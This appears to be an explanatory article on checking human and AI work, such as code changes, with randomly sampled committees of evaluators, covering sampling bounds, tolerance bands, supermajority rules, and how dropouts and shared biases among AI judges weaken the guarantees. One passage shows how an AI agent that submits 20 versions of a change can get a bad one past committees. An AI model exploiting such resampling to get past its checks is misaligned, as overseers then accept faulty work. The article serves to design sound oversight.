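# Verifying human and AI outputs with randomly sampled committees: assumptions, tolerances and the effect of committee size

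## Checking outputs with a randomly drawn committee

Verification by a randomly drawn committee is a way to decide whether to accept work when there are too few experts to examine everything. Someone submits an output, such as an answer, a mathematical proof, a report or a change to a computer program. The organisation receiving it randomly picks a small number of evaluators from a larger pool. Each evaluator votes to approve or reject the output, and the share of approving votes determines whether it is accepted. The evaluators may be people, AI models or a mixture. The scheme has no single founding paper and no standard protocol by that name. It draws on sampling statistics, theories of voting, work on AI judges and theoretical computer science.

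The shortage of checkers is easiest to measure in software, where programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, a proposed edit that colleagues read before it enters the shared code. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises a study of 720,542 engineers at 655 firms by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton. After a firm adopted AI coding agents, pull requests rose by 35.7% and the wait for approval by 56.1%, but the number of finished tasks rose by only 13.7%. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) likewise found that human bottlenecks later in the process hold back much of the gain from AI at earlier stages. Using AI to review code does not obviously clear the backlog. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers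 at one large company. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review, and those who used AI for it had no less trouble keeping up. Duma and colleagues, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review.

A single AI judge is the cheapest remedy. According to the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, OpenAI has a model review every internal pull request, and the reviewer and the code generator are parts of the same Codex model. But with only one judge, the result depends on that judge's biases. In *TRUST*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) list three that researchers have documented in AI judges: a preference for answers in a certain position, for longer answers, and for answers from the judge's own model family. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can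 also produce systematic errors in the oversight of AI. Drawing a committee by lot removes the dependence on any one judge, but it does not correct a bias shared by most of the pool.

### The procedure, followed on one code change

Suppose an AI agent submits a change to a company's billing program, in the code that calculates refunds for customers who cancel mid-month. The company has 600 evaluators and picks 15 at random to check the change. The numbers in this example are invented.

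| Term | Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | | a person, or one run of an AI model, judging one output and casting one vote | one engineer, or one model run with a fixed prompt |
| Pool | N | the declared set from which the company draws committees | 600 evaluators |
| Committee | n | the evaluators who judge this output | 15 evaluators |
| Pool share | p | the fraction of the whole pool that would approve | 420 of 600, or 0.70 |
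| Vote share | p̂ | the fraction of the committee that does approve | 11 of 15, or about 0.73 |
| Threshold | t | the share of approval at which the company accepts | 0.50 |
| Margin | m | the distance between pool share and threshold, \|p − t\| | 0.20 |
| Tolerance band | t ± ε | the interval around the threshold that yields no firm verdict | 0.45 to 0.55, so ε = 0.05 |
| Failure probability | δ | the permitted chance of a wrong verdict, relative to a chosen reference | 0.05 |

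The company sees the 11 votes out of 15. It never sees the 0.70, which it could learn only by asking all 600.

Whoever runs the check has to declare the pool of evaluators before the submission arrives. Lago, Castellana and Nemše (2026) give the most careful account of this step in *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems*. They work for GenLayer Labs, which develops a network that uses randomly drawn committees, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. They allow different pools for legal, mathematical and medical questions, but not a pool picked afterwards to favour a particular submission. The pool also can't be defined as "everyone who could judge this", because that doesn't specify how likely each evaluator is to be drawn. For an AI evaluator, the declaration has to cover the model, the prompt and the tools.

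Deciding who belongs in the pool is difficult. Newman and colleagues describe how the code's author or a software tool usually picks the reviewer at present. The reviewer tends to be someone who knows the code, which Woodruff reports was true of 82.8% of reviews in Chen and Stratton's data. A random draw from all 600 evaluators would ignore who knows the code. The company could instead limit the pool to the 40 engineers who work on billing, but the verdict would then represent only those 40.

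Next the company freezes the output and gives every evaluator the same version with the same instructions. If the agent uploads a correction after six votes, the other nine evaluators are judging a different change, and the 15 votes can't be counted together.

Freezing also determines how much the evaluators see. Huang and colleagues give a medical example in which two AI systems both calculate a patient's stroke-risk score correctly as 2, but one mixed up the patient's age with other measurements, skipped a rule and got the right answer by luck. An evaluator who saw only the score would pass both. For code, evaluators can be shown just the edited lines or the whole repository. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* reports that, in OpenAI's experience, reviews are considerably better when the reviewer sees the whole repository.

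The committee is then drawn so that every possible group of 15 has the same chance of selection. This equal chance makes it possible to estimate how all 600 would vote from only 15 votes, and sampling bounds describe how accurate the estimate is. Some designs use unequal chances. In TRUST, an auditing network proposed by Huang and colleagues, an evaluator's chance of selection depends on how much money they have deposited as a stake. The votes of such a committee estimate a share of the pool weighted by money, which can differ considerably from a share of its members.

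The 15 evaluators vote without seeing one another's votes. TRUST enforces this by having each evaluator submit a sealed vote and open it only later, which makes it harder to copy others or vote with the majority.

Lago and colleagues also require each evaluator to reach one overall verdict before the votes are counted, because counting each requirement separately can lead a company to accept a change that every evaluator would reject. Suppose the refund change must calculate correctly, be secure, and not slow the program down. Five of the 15 evaluators think it fails only on calculation, five only on security, and five only on speed. All 15 think it should be rejected, but each requirement has 10 approvals, so a company that counted requirement by requirement would accept it.

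Last, the company compares the vote share with the threshold. Without a tolerance band, 8 approvals out of 15 are enough. With 16 evaluators an 8–8 tie is possible, so the company must decide beforehand whether half the votes are enough to accept. With the band in the table, the company accepts the change if there are 9 or more approvals, rejects it if there are 6 or fewer, and refers it to a larger committee or a senior engineer if there are 7 or 8. The 11 approvals in the example are above the band, so the company accepts the change. Another draw might have led to a different decision, since with 70% of the pool in favour, about 87 committees in 100 would accept the change, 11 or 12 would refer it, and 1 or 2 would reject it.

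The threshold of one half is a convention, and there is reason to change it when one kind of error is worse than the other. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared the votes of four AI judges with those of a strict clinician on 50 answers from medical AI systems. When two approvals out of four were enough, the panel passed 16 answers that the clinician considered inappropriate. Requiring all four judges to approve roughly halved that number. A stricter rule can also reject more good answers.

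### What the scheme costs, and in what sense it scales

Declaring the pool is mostly a one-off expense, and freezing an output and drawing names cost almost nothing. Most of the money goes on the votes, and referrals add to the total. If one review takes half an hour, 15 human reviews take seven and a half hours, about as long as the median developer surveyed by Newman and colleagues spends reviewing in a week. For a company that now asks one or two colleagues to read each change, an all-human committee of 15 makes the shortage of reviewing time worse.

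In the example, asking the whole pool would take 40 times as many votes as asking the committee. The saving grows with the pool, since 15 votes give nearly as much information about 600,000 evaluators as about 600. The total number of votes still rises in proportion to the number of outputs, so twice as many code changes need twice as many votes.

Researchers use "scalable oversight" to mean something more demanding, that people's ability to check AI work should keep pace with AI. This standard keeps rising because AI systems take on ever more complex tasks and, as Bridgers, Jain and colleagues point out in *Human AI complementarity*, their outputs become harder for people to verify. Selecting committee members at random does not solve this problem. If a committee scheme keeps up with a large volume of AI output, that is because AI models cast most of the votes cheaply, so its reliability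 depends mainly on how good those votes are.

### Two things a verdict can be about

The company in the example accepted the refund change. It would also have accepted the change if it had asked all 600 evaluators, because 420 of them approve. The *pool verdict* is the decision that the whole pool would reach. The *correct verdict* is the decision that matches the facts about the output, such as whether the code calculates refunds properly. A guarantee about the draw applies only to the pool verdict. Lago and colleagues state explicitly that they aim for reproducibility relative to a declared pool, not truth. Reproducibility is easy to mistake for correctness, but it is still useful because without it the fate of a code change would depend on who happened to be on the committee.

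Suppose a code change has a subtle fault that miscalculates refunds for customers who cancel on 29 February. Of the 600 evaluators, 540 miss the fault and would approve the change, so the pool share is 0.90. The *competence* of the pool on this change, written q, is the chance that a randomly drawn evaluator judges it correctly, which is only 0.10. A committee of 15 will accept the faulty change more than 999 times in 1,000. A larger committee is even more likely to accept it, and the full pool is certain to. The procedure is therefore highly reproducible even though its verdict is wrong.

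AI models do fail together like this. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) describes a question on which most of the models confidently repeated a popular myth in similar words, while two gave a cautious answer that referred to the evidence. The system under test selected the minority answer because it scored the quality of the reasoning as well as the size of each group, whereas counting answers alone would have selected the myth.

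*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) tested groups of language models on a logic puzzle about choosing cards, using both its well-known form and a form with the same logic but no answer they could have memorised. On the unfamiliar form, the models that reasoned at length agreed almost completely, mostly on the wrong cards. Copying probably wasn't the main cause, because on the familiar form, hiding the other members' answers barely reduced agreement among these models. Private voting is a sensible protection against imitation, but it doesn't stop evaluators from making the same mistake independently.

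Another problem arises when the question has no settled answer. Suppose the instruction for the refund change was to "refund unused days", and nobody specified whether the day of cancellation counts as used. If 85% of the pool counts it as used, nearly every committee will reject a change that refunds that day. The committees will look well informed, but their verdict shows only how most of the pool interprets the instruction.

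A stable verdict does not show that a question is well posed. In a pilot by Lago and colleagues, 40 runs of AI models each cast one vote on each of 50 hand-picked cases. The researchers had built 37 cases to have a definite outcome, and the majority matched the intended outcome on all of them. They had deliberately left the other 13 underdetermined, yet nine of those passed the statistical test for a verdict that a fresh panel of 47 would reproduce. No independent expert confirmed that the 13 cases were open, and hand-picked cases cannot show how often this happens elsewhere.

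Disagreement is not a reliable sign of loose wording either, because hard cases can also cause it. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared four automatic ways of judging AI agents with human labels. The two human annotators agreed least on whether an agent had complied with policy, and on that question none of the four methods matched the labels more often than a rule that always answers "compliant". We cannot tell from the votes alone whether the policy was vague or the cases were hard.

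The billing company's two problems need different fixes. It can catch the 29 February fault with a test that runs the code on that date, or with a reviewer who knows to look for it. To resolve the cancellation day problem, somebody has to rewrite the instruction. Adding more evaluators from the same pool would not help with either problem.

### Where the parts come from

The oldest mathematical result behind this method comes from the Marquis de Condorcet's *Essai* of 1785 on majority decisions. Condorcet assumed that one alternative is objectively correct and that jurors judge independently and are right more often than not. He proved that, under these assumptions, a larger jury is more likely to reach the correct verdict. The 29 February example violates the assumption that jurors are right more often than not.

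Ancient Athens already chose its juries by lot. In *Representative Social Choice*, Qiu (2024) treats a jury as a random sample that decides on behalf of a population, and asks how far the sample's choice can differ from the population's. Qiu studies preferences. The pool verdict is by definition the right answer to what a population wants, but it can be wrong about a refund calculation.

In acceptance sampling, a factory inspects a few items from a batch and accepts or rejects the whole batch based on the number of defects. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig published inspection tables for this method in 1941. A committee is a sample of judges rather than products, and the judges all look at the same product.

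In 2024, Verga and colleagues proposed replacing one large AI judge with a panel of diverse models. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) takes a panel's majority answer and uses the fraction of models that agree as a measure of confidence, so that the system can decline to answer when agreement is low. Somebody chose the models in panels like these, so the statistics of random draws do not automatically apply to them.

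In interactive proofs, an idea from theoretical computer science, a checker with limited resources questions a far more powerful prover. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* applies this idea to human judgement. It models the human whom the checker consults as giving random answers, each with some probability, and uses a protocol such as debate to skip most of a computation too large to run in full. The security depends on how the questioning is structured, not on how many people are consulted.

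## How a small random sample represents a large pool of evaluators

The billing company saw 11 approvals from 15 evaluators, a vote share of 0.73, when the share of the whole pool was 0.70. It could have been less lucky. In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published an inequality that limits how often a random draw misses by a given amount. For a committee of n evaluators it reads:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

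The left side is the chance that the vote share and the pool share differ by ε or more. The right side depends only on n and ε, not on the evaluators' competence or the size of the pool. To get the guarantee, the company only has to draw the committee at random.

To find the committee size for a chosen failure probability δ, set the right side to at most δ and take logarithms:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

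With δ = 0.01, ln(2/δ) is about 5.30, so a tolerance of 0.10 requires 265 evaluators, 0.05 requires 1,060, and 0.02 requires about 6,600. If the company kept drawing committees of 265 from the same pool, at most one in 100 would have a vote share that differed from the pool's by 0.10 or more.

Halving the tolerance ε quadruples the required committee size, because the size is proportional to 1/ε². Reducing the failure probability δ has a much smaller effect. At a tolerance of 0.10, cutting δ from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the committee size only from 265 to 381.

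These committees are much larger than the company's 15. Even with δ = 0.05, the inequality guarantees only that the vote share of 15 evaluators is within about 0.35 of the pool share. On this evidence alone, a vote share of 0.73 is compatible with a pool share as low as 0.38.

The inequality also covers scores. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the general form, in which each value can lie anywhere between two fixed limits and the bound depends on the size of the error relative to the distance between those limits. If evaluators score an output from 0 to 10, the average score of a committee of 265 will be within one point of the pool's average at least 99 times in 100.

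### Why the inequality holds

Count each approval as 1 and each rejection as 0, and consider first the committees whose vote share comes out too high. Hoeffding's proof works with the exponential of the surplus of approvals, exp(sn(p̂ − p)), where s can be any positive number. This quantity is enormous for a committee with a large surplus. If its average over all possible draws is small, such committees must be rare:

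P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−snε) × average of exp(sn(p̂ − p))

Suppose for the moment that each evaluator is an independent draw. The average then splits into n equal factors, one for each evaluator, and each factor is at most exp(s²/8) whatever the pool share is. The 8 comes from the variance of a yes/no vote, p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/4. Multiplying these factors by exp(−snε) gives the bound exp(−snε + ns²/8). This holds for any positive s and is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). The same argument works for vote shares that are too low, and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2.

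The company's draws are not independent, because it can't pick the same engineer twice for one committee. Hoeffding showed that the average of any convex function (one that curves upwards, as the exponential does) is no larger when drawing without replacement than when drawing with it, so the inequality still holds. Bardenet and Maillard (2013) restate this result in *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement*. The dependence even helps, because each approver drawn leaves fewer to draw later, which pulls the vote share back towards the pool share.

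### Why the size of the pool hardly matters

The formula does not include the population size, N. Macmillan's *Sampling from large populations*, a page from a statistics textbook, explains this by comparing sampling to tasting soup. If the soup is well stirred, how well a spoonful represents it depends on the size of the spoon, not the size of the pot. The textbook's rule of thumb is that this holds when the population is at least 20 times the size of the sample.

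The standard deviation of the vote share, its typical distance from the pool share, shows how small the effect of N is:

√( p(1 − p)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1) )

With p = 0.70 and a committee of 15, this is 0.117 for a pool of 600 and 0.118 for a pool of 600,000.

A small pool needs nearly as large a committee as a very large one, unless the committee makes up a sizeable part of the pool. Serfling (1974) proved a sharper inequality that accounts for the fraction of the pool sampled by replacing n in the exponent with n / (1 − (n − 1)/N). The table gives the committee sizes that follow from the two inequalities when δ = 0.01.

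| Tolerance ε | Hoeffding, any pool | Serfling, pool of 600 | Serfling, pool of 600,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 265 | 185 | 265 |
| 0.05 | 1,060 | 384 | 1,058 |
| 0.02 | 6,623 | 552 | 6,551 |

At a tolerance of 0.05, Hoeffding's formula requires more evaluators than the billing company has, while Serfling's requires 384. At a tolerance of 0.02, the company may as well ask all its evaluators. The difference between the two formulas is usually modest when the sample is less than half the pool. In most of Bardenet and Maillard's simulations on populations of 10,000, the two bounds stayed close until the sample reached about half the population.

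*Representative Committees of Peers* (Meir, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2021) uses the same mathematics to study random committees that decide yes/no questions for a population. It compares how many voters disagree with the committee's decisions and how many disagree when everyone votes. A random committee of three produces at most about 32% more disagreement on average, however large the population, and the excess shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for larger committees of n members. The paper also proves that no rule that picks a committee by how similar voters' opinions are does better than random selection in the worst case.

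Pool size matters in the model if each vote has a fixed price and a bad decision hurts every member of the pool. Mistakes then hurt more people in a larger pool, so the best committee size grows as N^(2/3), where N is the pool size. A pool 1,000 times larger justifies a committee 100 times larger.

### The exact laws

Hoeffding's inequality gives only an upper limit. If we know the pool share, we can calculate the exact chance of each possible vote result, with a different formula for each of the two ways of drawing the committee.

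One is to draw fresh evaluators from a population that never runs out. An AI model that answers a little differently on each run is a population of this kind, and each new run is a draw from it. The number of approvals then follows the binomial law:

P(k approvals) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k evaluators from n.

The other is to draw from a fixed list of votes without picking any of them twice. If A of the N votes on the list are approvals, the number of approvals on the committee follows the hypergeometric law:

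P(k approvals) = C(A, k) × C(N − A, n − k) / C(N, n)

This formula counts committees. Suppose a pool has five evaluators, of whom Ana, Ben and Carla would approve an output and Dev and Eva would reject it. There are ten possible committees of three. A committee rejects the output only if it includes both Dev and Eva, as three of the ten do, so the chance that a random committee contradicts the pool is 0.30.

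Now suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are three copies of one AI model with the same blind spot, and always vote alike. There are still ten equally likely committees, and three of them still reject the output. The hypergeometric law therefore doesn't require the listed votes to be independent. All the randomness comes from the draw, so Lago and colleagues make no assumption about how the votes on the list came about.

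When the committee is the whole pool (n = N), its verdict always matches the pool's. Under the binomial law, no committee size guarantees a match. For example, if 60% of a model's runs would approve an output, a committee of five fresh runs rejects it about 32 times in 100.

The binomial law requires the runs to be independent. Lago and colleagues point out that separate runs of one model can be independent draws even though they share that model's biases, because p already includes the shared bias. Independence fails when one chance event affects several runs, such as a search tool going down or a provider reusing a stored answer. Lago and colleagues could not rule out such events in their pilot.

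### How loose the bound can be

TRUST (Huang et al.) applies a one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality to a majority vote of independent evaluators, each correct with probability q = 0.70. For 7 evaluators, the bound on the chance of a wrong majority is 0.57, which is true but useless because a single evaluator is wrong only 30% of the time. Adding up the binomial probabilities gives the actual chance, about 0.13. For 21 evaluators, the bound is 0.19 and the actual chance is about 0.026.

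A company that relied on the bound would therefore hire too many evaluators. In this example, the bound gives a committee of 38 to get the chance of a wrong majority below 0.05, but 17 evaluators are enough. Both figures are about reaching the correct verdict, so they depend on the evaluators making their mistakes independently, which the guarantee for a random draw from a list does not.

The bound is loose partly because it must hold for every possible pool share, including an even split, where votes vary most. Bernstein's inequality, which Bardenet and Maillard extend to drawing without replacement, uses the pool's actual variance. If 95% of a pool would approve an output, 272 evaluators are enough under this inequality for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, instead of 1,060. There is no saving for an evenly split pool. The company doesn't know the variance beforehand, but Bardenet and Maillard also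 provide a version that estimates it from the votes.

Another way to use fewer evaluators is to calculate the smallest sufficient committee exactly. The answer depends on p, which is unknown and could take infinitely many values. *Exact Computation of Minimum Sample Size for Estimation of Binomial Parameters* (Chen, 2007) proves that the worst case always occurs at one of fewer than 2n + 4 values, so a computer can check them all.

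For fresh draws with δ = 0.01, Chen's minimum is 171 evaluators at a tolerance of 0.10 and 671 at 0.05. Hoeffding's formula gives more than 1.5 times as many in both cases. At a tolerance of 0.10, an older formula that Chen attributes to Bernoulli's theorem gives 2,500, and the usual bell-curve approximation gives 166, which is slightly too few.

*Hypergeometric Distribution Revisited* (George, 2024) turns known bounds for sampling from a fixed list into explicit confidence intervals and sample sizes. George found that these bounds were hard to locate and often written in confusing notation. Hoeffding's formula is fine when a company needs only a quick figure that is certain to be large enough, but the exact calculation can require fewer votes, which makes it worth doing when each vote takes an engineer half an hour.

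### What the committee stands for: a list, a population or a growing list

So far, "the pool" has meant two things. The 600 evaluators in the billing example are a fixed list if each has one settled answer. But if some are AI runs that might answer differently tomorrow, the company may care about all the answers those models could give. Lago and colleagues distinguish three things that a committee's verdict can refer to.

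| Reference object | What the committee tries to reproduce | Law for the number of approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | the decision of N votes that are already settled | hypergeometric |
| Population | the decision implied by a declared source of fresh evaluators | binomial |
| Growing lists | the decision that ever longer lists would settle on | hypergeometric at each length |

This distinction matters in their pilot, which collected 40 votes on each of 50 cases. Treating each case's 40 votes as a fixed list, they calculated that a committee of seven drawn from it would reproduce the list's decision at least 99% of the time in 47 cases. The other three cases were close to the threshold and needed committees of 26, 34 and 39. From the same votes, they could not establish for any case that seven fresh runs would reproduce the population's decision.

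The two results don't conflict, because the first treats the 40 votes as the whole population and the second treats them as a sample from a larger one. Even if all 40 votes are approvals, the approval share in the larger population could be as low as about 0.83 at the strict confidence level that Lago and colleagues used. At that share, seven fresh runs would reach the wrong decision nearly 2% of the time, which is above the 1% limit.

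A fixed list of 40 votes is too short to supply 47 different votes, so it can't be used to assess a committee of 47. Lago and colleagues could still certify 45 of the 50 cases against the population with a committee of that size.

The choice between the two laws can also depend on what is already known. Suppose a company collects 600 fresh runs of a model and then picks 15 at random. The number of approvals among the 15 follows the binomial law before anyone looks at the 600 votes, and the hypergeometric law once those votes are known.

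A company that uses a list in place of a population therefore runs two risks. The committee may differ from the list, and the list may differ from the population. A larger committee reduces only the first risk. If 51% of a population would approve an output, a list of 1,500 votes from that population will have a majority against the output about one time in five. A committee that matches the list perfectly will then wrongly reject the output.

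If a company keeps adding evaluators and uses its current list to approximate some ideal population, it also needs a justified limit on how far the current share of approvals can be from the final share. The share can change a lot as the list grows, for example if the first 600 evaluators are engineers and the next 10,000 are AI runs. Proving that the share eventually converges isn't enough, because that doesn't establish how long the list has to be. If 70% of the current list approves and the final share can differ by at most 0.10, the final decision is to accept. With a possible difference of 0.25, the current list isn't enough to determine the decision.

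### What breaks the random draw

All of these guarantees assume that the people or models who vote are the ones the draw selected. According to Pew Research Center (2010), the key to survey sampling is giving everyone in the population a chance of being included and being able to calculate that chance. A sample of volunteers doesn't meet this condition. Suppose the billing company emails all 600 evaluators and counts whoever replies. People who have spotted a problem may be more likely to answer. If 30% of the 180 opponents reply but only 10% of the 420 supporters do, the company receives 54 rejections and 42 approvals, and rejects a change that 70% of the pool would accept. Doubling the number of replies from each group would leave the vote share unchanged. Macmillan's textbook states that a larger sample can never fix a biased sampling method.

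Dropouts can bias a committee even when it was drawn properly. Rejecting a code change often takes longer than approving it, because the evaluator has to explain the fault. Suppose 45% of a pool would approve a change, and 95% of approvers but only half of rejecters meet the deadline. About 61% of the votes that arrive will be approvals. Drawing substitutes doesn't help, because they face the same deadline.

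The company can safely handle missing votes by counting them first as approvals and then as rejections, and checking whether the result changes. If 13 of 15 evaluators answer and 11 approve, the change passes whatever the other two think. If only 10 answer and 8 approve, the missing five could change the result, so the company has to wait for them or refer the change. In TRUST, an evaluator who submits a sealed vote and then fails to open it loses their stake for that round, but this penalty doesn't cover people who never submit a vote. Meir and colleagues mention a third approach, in which the organiser adjusts the chances of selection for groups more likely to decline. This works only if the members who decline would have voted much like similar members who accept.

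AI evaluators drop out too, when a run crashes or returns something unreadable. Lago and colleagues' formal model counts a malformed answer as a rejection. When they counted every failed run in their pilot as an approval, the decision changed in only one of the 50 cases. A company should still set the rule beforehand, so that no one can choose it to get the result they want in a close case.

The actual pool may also differ from the declared one. Engineers leave, and a provider may update a model without changing its name. If 60 of the 600 evaluators have been replaced, the pool share can move by up to 0.10, enough to turn 55% approval into 45%. This change can't be detected from the votes, because the committee represents the new pool. In the pilot, Lago and colleagues removed their 18 evaluator configurations one at a time, and again only one decision changed. This is mildly reassuring,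 but most of their hand-picked cases were far from the threshold.

Pollsters can check their methods against elections. Pew's final poll in 2004 put George W. Bush at 51%, and he won 50.7% of the vote. A company could run a similar check by occasionally asking its whole pool of evaluators to judge an output that a committee has already judged.

Even a perfectly random sample can mislead if someone uses its votes to choose the output. Qiu notes that simple sampling bounds no longer apply when an option was picked because it did well in the sample. Suppose an AI agent writes 20 versions of a code change, each of which only 40% of the pool would approve, and the company draws a new committee of 15 for each. Any one version has about a 9% chance of getting the 9 approvals it needs, but the chance that at least one of the 20 gets them is about 86%.

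The company can avoid this by drawing a fresh committee for the winning version and ignoring the earlier votes. Or it can make every committee large enough for all 20 estimates to hold at once, by dividing δ by 20 in the sample-size formula. For a tolerance of 0.10 and an overall failure probability of 0.01, each committee then needs 415 evaluators instead of 265.

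## Tolerance on the vote share: clear, close and undecided cases

A company deciding whether to accept a code change only needs to know which side of the threshold the pool share is on. If 95% of the pool would approve, the vote share can be off by 0.40 without changing the decision, but if only 51% would approve, an error of 0.02 can reverse it. How hard a case is to decide therefore depends on its margin, m = |p − t|, which Lago and colleagues call its clarity.

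### Why close cases need much larger committees

A committee contradicts the pool only if its vote share misses by at least m in the direction of the threshold. By the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of this is at most exp(−2nm²), so a failure probability of δ requires

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2m²)

The formula for estimating the pool share had 2/δ in place of 1/δ because it also covered misses away from the threshold, which can't change the verdict. With a threshold of 0.50 and δ = 0.01, the committee sizes are:

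| Margin m | Pool share | Hoeffding's formula | Exact binomial calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 58 | 31 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 231 | about 130 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 922 | about 540 |
| 0.02 | 0.52 | 5,757 | about 3,400 |

The required committee size grows as 1/m², where m is the margin, so a margin five times smaller needs a committee 25 times larger. The exact calculation requires about 40% fewer votes in the closer cases, but the size still grows as 1/m².

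A cleverer procedure can't escape this law either. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BARS*, study rules that watch the votes arrive and stop whenever the evidence is strong enough. They prove that, for a two-way vote, any such rule needs on average at least a constant times ln(1/δ)/m² votes to certify which side has the majority. (They measure the gap between the two sides, which is 2m when the threshold is one half.)

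If the margin is zero, the company cannot settle the verdict by drawing more people from a population, however many it draws. Large committees will still reach each verdict about half the time. The company can settle the verdict only if it has a fixed list of people and asks everyone on it.

The formula depends on the margin, which the company doesn't know before the vote. A committee of 231 is large enough if the margin is at least 0.10, but the company can't be sure in advance that it will be.

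### The tolerance band

A tolerance band deals with this by allowing a third outcome. The company accepts if p̂ ≥ t + ε, rejects if p̂ ≤ t − ε, and otherwise gives no verdict.

With t = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and n = 231, the company accepts a change with 139 or more approvals, rejects it with 92 or fewer, and leaves the case undecided with 93 to 138. The company would accept a change that most of the pool opposes only if the committee's vote share exceeded the pool share by more than 0.10. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of that is below 1% whatever the pool share is, so the company no longer has to assume anything about the margin.

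The table compares this rule with a simple majority vote of the same 231 evaluators. In every row the pool verdict is to accept.

| Pool share | Band: accept | Band: no verdict | Band: reject (wrong) | Simple majority: reject (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.3% | 99.6% | 0.04% | 38% |
| 0.55 | 6.5% | 93.5% | almost never | 6% |
| 0.60 | 51% | 49% | almost never | 0.1% |
| 0.65 | 94.5% | 5.5% | almost never | almost never |
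| 0.70 | 99.9% | 0.1% | almost never | almost never |

The band is most useful when the pool is almost evenly split, where a simple majority is little better than a coin toss. Its drawback is greatest at a pool share of 0.60, where a simple majority would be right 999 times in 1,000 but the band leaves the company without a verdict about half the time. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a firm verdict with 99% probability only when the margin is at least 2ε, which here means a pool share of at least 0.70 or at most 0.30.

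The 1% limit applies to all the outputs a committee judges, so the error rate among firm verdicts alone can be higher. At a pool share of 0.51, firm verdicts are very rare, but about 12% of them are wrong. Liu and colleagues give the same warning about their own guarantee. The difference matters little when most outputs are clear cases, but it matters a lot when the committee is sent only disputed ones.

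Suppose the company keeps its 231 evaluators and widens the band. At a pool share of 0.51, the chance of a wrong verdict falls from 38% with no band to 3% at ε = 0.05 and 0.04% at ε = 0.10. At a pool share of 0.60, the chance of no verdict rises from zero with no band to 7% at ε = 0.05, 49% at ε = 0.10 and about 94% at ε = 0.15. A band of ε = 0.05 therefore removes most of the wrong verdicts at 0.51 while leaving few cases undecided at 0.60, and widening it further mostly produces more undecided cases.

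The company can also keep the limit on wrong verdicts at 1% and vary the committee size. A band of ε = 0.05 then requires 922 evaluators and guarantees a firm verdict for pool shares outside 0.40 to 0.60. With ε = 0.20, 58 evaluators are enough, but the guarantee covers only pool shares below 0.10 or above 0.90. The wider band costs less per output but leaves more work for whoever handles the undecided cases.

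Liu and colleagues tested a rule of this kind on mathematics questions, using up to 16 answers per question from a small language model. Sixteen answers were too few for the version with proven guarantees, so they used a version they had calibrated by experiment. On school-level word problems, it used 22.3% fewer answers than a fixed sample of eight and declined 18.8% of the questions. On a harder set, 82.5% of the answers it gave were correct, but it declined about half of the difficult questions. They stress that a refusal shows only that this rule could not decide within this budget, so the question may still have a clear answer.

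The widest possible band gives a verdict only when the committee is unanimous, but unanimity is weak evidence when judges share their mistakes. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) applied this rule to panels of 16 AI votes that predicted the results of A/B tests, in which a company tries two versions of a product on its users. Panels that mixed two models were unanimous on 26% of the tests, and on those tests their agreement with the real outcomes was 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Requiring two full panels to be unanimous raised agreement only to 0.39 and reduced the share of tests with a verdict to 21%.

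### Supermajority rules

A rule that requires two-thirds approval differs from a band, although 55% approval is not enough under either. The rule still gives a verdict on every output, but it moves the threshold, so the question becomes whether two-thirds of the pool approves rather than whether most of it does.

Changing the threshold changes which cases are close. At a pool share of 0.60, the margin is 0.10 under majority rule and 0.067 under a two-thirds rule, so the committee needed for a 1% error grows from 231 to 519 evaluators. The verdict also changes from accept to reject. A pool share of 0.66 is easy to decide under majority rule, but would take more than 50,000 evaluators under the two-thirds rule.

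A company can use a supermajority and a band together, since they solve different problems. A supermajority makes sense when accepting a bad change is worse than rejecting a good one. A band helps when the company can do something useful with an undecided case, such as asking more people. If it simply rejects every undecided case, its band of 0.40 to 0.60 works the same as requiring 60% approval.

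### Repeated Checking with Regeneration

When an AI model wrote the output, another option is to discard any output that fails and generate a new one. Watts and Sokol called this Repeated Checking with Regeneration in their 2026 paper, *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*. A generator produces an output, and n checkers, which are separate runs of one AI model, each vote on it. If at least k approve, the system releases the output. Otherwise, the generator produces new outputs until one passes.

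Let b be the share of the generator's outputs that are bad. Let G and B be the chances that a good and a bad output, respectively, collect at least k approvals, which follow from the binomial law. The share of released outputs that are bad is

bB / (bB + (1 − b)G)

and the average cost of a released output, in multiples of the cost of generating one, is

(1 + nc) / (bB + (1 − b)G)

where c is the cost of one check relative to generating one output. The denominator is the chance that an output passes, so a stricter rule costs more because the generator has to try more often.

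To choose n and k, Watts and Sokol generate a sample of outputs, label them good or bad, and have 50 checkers vote on each. They then try many pairs of n and k, discard any pair that another beats on both cost and failure rate, and take the cheapest that meets the target. They predict each pair's performance in two ways. The simple estimate uses one average approval rate for good outputs and one for bad. It is too optimistic because convincing bad outputs pass more often than the average bad output. The detailed estimate gives each sampled output its own approval rate.

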